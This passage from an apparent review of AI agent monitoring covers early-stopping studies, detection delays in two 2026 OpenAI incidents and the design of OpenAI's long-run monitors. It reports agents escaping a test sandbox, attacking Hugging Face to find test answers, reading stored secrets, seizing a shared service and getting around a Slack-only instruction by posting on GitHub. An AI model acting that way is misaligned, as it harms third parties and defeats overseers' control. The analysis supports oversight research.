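The result fits with the other trials. A fresh attempt had a higher ceiling than rollback in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, and Dubey's successful repairs came after the agent had produced an answer. But retrying wastes the compute used on the failed attempt, and a coding agent may not be able to restart cleanly after deleting or changing files. Li and colleagues tested the interventions only on search and exam questions, even though they found that early confidence was more informative on command-line tasks. They also didn't compare BrowseConf-Neg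 with a system that made the same number of attempts and took the most common answer, so some of its gain may come from trying several times.

### Stopping to save compute

The simplest intervention is to stop the run. Kumar and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every CURA alarm had ended the run immediately. With a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, stopping would have saved 28% of the output tokens but lowered the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. With a threshold that flagged 2%, it would have saved 18% of the tokens and lowered the share to 78.7%. E-valuator did worse on mathematics problems, where a similar saving lowered the share solved by eight points. However, Kumar and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same runs they used to measure the savings, so their results may be somewhat optimistic.

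Stopping a run does much less harm when nobody needs the agent's work. A benchmark run only has to show whether the agent can solve the task, so it can end as soon as the outcome is clear. EarlyEval (September 2026) stops runs early to make benchmarks cheaper. It trains one classifier to recognise runs that will succeed and another to recognise runs that will fail. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted outcome as the result.

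EarlyEval cut the number of steps by 13–26% on three benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, TerminalBench and Toolathlon). It saved up to 44% of input tokens and up to 29% of output tokens. The input saving is probably larger because agents usually resend the whole history at every step, so later steps use more input tokens. If every step adds the same amount of text, removing the last 25% of steps saves about 1 − 0.75², or 44%, of input tokens.

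EarlyEval's predictions were right 89–97% of the time, and each agent's measured success rate changed by one or two percentage points on average. The success rate changed less than the individual results because successes recorded as failures partly cancel failures recorded as successes. For example, if EarlyEval makes six errors of the first kind and five of the second in 100 runs, 11% of the results are wrong but the success rate moves by one point. EarlyEval is accurate enough to track large improvements during development, but it could reverse the order of two agents whose success rates are within a point or two of each other.

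These savings may not carry over to live monitoring. Some of EarlyEval's features come from the benchmark's reference solution, which an operator doesn't have for a new task. Also, stopping a run because EarlyEval predicts success works for scoring a benchmark, but it would leave a user with unfinished work.

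## Detection times in deployed agents

In most of these trials, software responded to an alarm immediately. When an agent causes trouble outside a test, people have to notice it, work out whose agent it is, stop it and tell the organisation it harmed. The records of two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are detailed enough to time these stages separately. In both, the agents were working on internal research tasks without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the timings may not apply to agents that customers use.

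### The Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes statistics through an online portal. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files there. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, these included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

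Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI found it in a retrospective review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after the access.

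OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tip-offs. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

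Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gets 84 days by using the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email. The actual interval was just under 83 days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some agents got out and looked for the answers to their test on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's internal systems to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The attack ended on 13 July.

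Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and the activity came from agents in later test runs. Responders saw no link to Hugging Face at first. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, and in the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys.

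On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

These times can be converted into steps, but only very roughly. Dubach, a blogger who cites Hugging Face's own timeline, reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 900 actions between OpenAI's alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Many agents shared the work, so the number for any one run would be much lower.

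### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to one of the cyberattack tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

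Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the first access to Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had noticed the behaviour about 46 days before that access, and an alert had reached responders 14 days before it. These earlier warnings came from different runs, so they don't mark the onset of the July attack as defined for a single run. But a more sensitive monitor might have made little difference if the responders had still decided to let the tests continue.

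### The delays compared

The table counts days from the first known access to the affected system.

| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI noticed | at most 54 | 8.3, through later activity |
| OpenAI traced it to its own agents | at most 54 | about 9 |
| Someone acted to stop it | 88, by taking the portal offline | 8.5, by stopping test runs |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 83 | about 9 |
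| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 97 | about 10 |

Attribution took no extra time in the Medicare case because OpenAI found the access in its own records. In the other case, Hugging Face could see the damage but OpenAI had the agents' records, so the two companies had to compare evidence to link the damage to the agents.

These figures measure delays across whole organisations, including an inbox that staff checked once a day, rather than the detection delay of a step-by-step monitor. If a monitor had flagged the Medicare access immediately, it would have removed the first 54 days, but OpenAI might still have spent 29 days investigating before it sent the email.

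Publicised incidents are also a selected sample, because companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose them (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). Fortune (2026) describes an earlier case in which a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them.

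This selection can bias the delays in either direction. If a monitor stops a run at its first unauthorised step, there is usually nothing for a newspaper to report, so the public record leaves out many of the fastest detections. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, which have no detection time. The Medicare access would probably still be unnoticed if OpenAI hadn't reviewed its old runs.

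Compulsory reporting would give a better sample. In November, Stanciuc wrote in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) that Australia would require AI companies to report hacks. The official recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The government accepted the recommendation but didn't publish the review's findings. In September, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) had reported that investigators would look at why government systems failed to detect the access, but the public still has no answer from the review.

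### How OpenAI monitors long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a way to publish them publicly on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. An hour gives a monitor a reasonable chance to intervene before publication. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but it was too late to undo the harm because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

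After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far. OpenAI argues that checking single actions isn't enough, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore causes a delay and takes some of the user's attention, which is much better than losing the run.

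OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no recall, detection delay or false-alarm rate. The model may not have misbehaved in the same way each time, so some of the difference could be chance. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out, so the low-severity rating seems to rely partly on luck.

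OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. False alarms were apparently common enough to be a nuisance, but outsiders can't tell whether they affected 1% or 30% of healthy sessions.

This account came out on 20 July, the same day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. According to the technical report, OpenAI had mainly monitored model reasoning in internal coding work, while the attack came from research workloads. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. Its monitors check the model's reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for problems such as deception, data theft or sabotage.

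According to the report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

Under this rule, responders need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Pausing when in doubt makes sense if a pause causes little disruption and the agent could do irreversible harm, since both lower the break-even probability for intervening. However, the 30-minute targets exclude the time the monitor takes to flag the activity. The number of false alarms also depends on the number of runs, so a rate of one per 100,000 runs would still mean 10,000 false alarms over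 a billion runs.

OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI revised the system after the attack and reports no false-alarm rate with the claim.

A separate safeguard in OpenAI's coding product uses a second model to review tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident. This is the closest OpenAI comes to reporting recall, but this result also lacks a figure for how often harmless actions would be flagged.

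### How much real-time detection an agent needs

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors come from companies, universities and civil society groups, offers criteria for deciding which agents need close monitoring. By real-time failure detection it means a monitor that can either halt the agent or refer the problem to a person. The need for it depends on three factors:

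| Factor | More detection | Less detection |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive data, changes to critical code, effects on health or safety | Scheduling, summarising, writing a CV |
| Reversibility | Payments, deleted or overwritten data, sent messages | Work in an isolated test environment |
| Affordances, or what the agent's design lets it do | Free choice of tools, memory that lasts across sessions, extended planning | Fixed tools and workflows |

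Stakes and reversibility directly affect where to set the alarm threshold, because they determine how much harm an alarm could prevent. The more freedom an agent's affordances give it, the more likely its failures are to be subtle or to spread. Partnership on AI recommends layering checks before an action, while it runs and across steps, since no single check catches every failure. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm users or miss critical failures. It doesn't specify how fast detection should be or how many false alarms are acceptable.

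The two incidents suggest a problem with applying these criteria to an agent's assigned task. The Medicare agent was gathering information about public spending, which looks like low-stakes work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in a test environment, which Partnership on AI classifies as reversible. In both cases, the agents reached systems their tasks did not require. An operator would do better to rate an agent by what it could reach if its restrictions failed. By that measure, the agents in both incidents would have been among those needing the closest monitoring.
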